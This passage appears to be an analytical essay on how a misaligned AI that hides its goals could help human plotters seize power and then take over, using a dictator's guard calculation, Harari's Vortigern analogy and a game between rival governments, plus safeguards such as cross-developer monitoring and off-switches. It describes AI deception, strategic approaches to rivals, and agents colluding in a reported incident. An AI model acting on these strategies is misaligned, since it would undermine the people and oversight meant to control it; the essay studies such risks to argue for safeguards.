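In their Forethought report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that people who used a misaligned AI to seize power might soon lose that power to the AI. If developers unknowingly failed to align an AI, plotters might use it believing it was loyal. Their coup "might well temporarily succeed", until the AI systems seized power themselves. The researchers think people would be less likely to attempt a coup with an AI that was obviously misaligned, so the danger comes mainly from one that hides its goals.

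The plotters would help such an AI because, as heads of state, generals or company directors, they would have the authority it lacked. If they then replaced human soldiers and officials with machines, they would also remove the people best placed to protect them from the AI.

Suppose a dictator has a 70% chance of staying in power if he keeps his human guards, who could also stop a disloyal AI. Robot guards would raise this to 90% if the AI is loyal and lower it to zero if it isn't. He should switch to robots if he thinks the chance that the AI is loyal is above 78%. An AI that had served him perfectly throughout the coup could easily convince him of that, whatever its real goals were.

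The dictator's human supporters would have a similar problem with him because, as Forethought points out, he could replace even his closest allies with AI systems. A general who helped in return for a seat in the government would have no troops left to enforce the bargain. Both the dictator and the general could therefore lose from a successful coup. Forethought argues that even very powerful people have good reason to support safeguards while none of them knows who would end up in control.

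### Hired soldiers who stay to rule

Harari compared AI to hired soldiers in the same talk at Davos. He told the story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons, whose people were losing a war against the Picts and Scots to the north. Vortigern hired Anglo-Saxon warriors from across the sea, and they won the war. They then noticed that the country was rich and its people were weak and divided, so they took it over.

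Harari said people understand this danger with human mercenaries, who have minds of their own and may rebel. He thinks world leaders who want AI to fight their wars don't expect it to take power from them, because they don't accept that it can think. He called the story of Vortigern a myth, so it illustrates the danger but isn't evidence of how often hired soldiers turn on their employers.

Vortigern's Britons invited Anglo-Saxon warriors in and paid them, which makes them a better comparison than the conquest of Mexico for a faction that uses AI against its rivals. But a government might be able to train an AI from scratch, read records of its work and switch it off, at least while it controlled the computers. Vortigern could do none of this with his mercenaries. On the other hand, the Anglo-Saxons needed ships to bring reinforcements, whereas an AI could add copies on any chips it could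 access.

In the World Economic Forum talk, Harari also says he expects most countries to use AI systems loyal to a foreign company or government, probably American or Chinese. A country that bought such a system for its army could be betrayed even if the AI was perfectly aligned with the people who made it.

### Reasons rivals might refuse

Rivals have often united against a common danger. Tlaxcala was a union of four states, and Ocon thinks its wars with the Mexica strengthened that union. But such alliances can form late. The Soviet Union signed a pact with Nazi Germany in 1939 and became Britain's ally only after Germany invaded it in 1941. Rivals seem to unite more readily against an enemy that is already attacking them than against one that is offering to help. An AI that openly attacked everyone would probably unite its opponents, but one that approached them separately or hid its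 aims might not.

Many governments would also distrust an offer from an AI that admitted it wanted power. OpenAI shut down the main model in the July incident once it learned what the agents had done, so at least one developer gave up a valuable system that had misbehaved. But Tlaxcala distrusted the Spaniards too, and fought them at first. It joined them because it distrusted the Mexica more. A government's response to an AI's offer may therefore depend less on how much it trusts the AI than on whether it distrusts its rivals more. Distrust would also do little to protect people from an AI they believed was an ordinary tool.

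Trustworthy AI could do more, because it would make refusal safer. In the earlier table, a government that refuses loses everything if its rival accepts. Suppose a trustworthy AI could defend that government well enough to keep 7 of its 10, and that these defences cut the value of accepting alone from 12 to 8. Refusing would then be better whether the rival refused (10 rather than 8) or accepted (7 rather than 3), so the two governments would no longer need to trust each other.

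Such defences would work only if the trustworthy AI was nearly as capable as the misaligned one and people could tell them apart. Forethought suggests having AI systems from several developers monitor one another, and buying military AI from more than one developer, so that no one could control the whole army through a single hidden loyalty. It also proposes fitting military machines with simple off-switches that would work even if the AI inside them had turned against its owners.

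Nobody knows whether different developers' systems would report one another or cooperate in secret. Most of the agents in the OpenAI incident appear to have been copies of one model, so their cooperation is weak evidence of how rival companies' systems would behave. If one developer got far ahead of the rest, its competitors' AI might not be able to check its systems.
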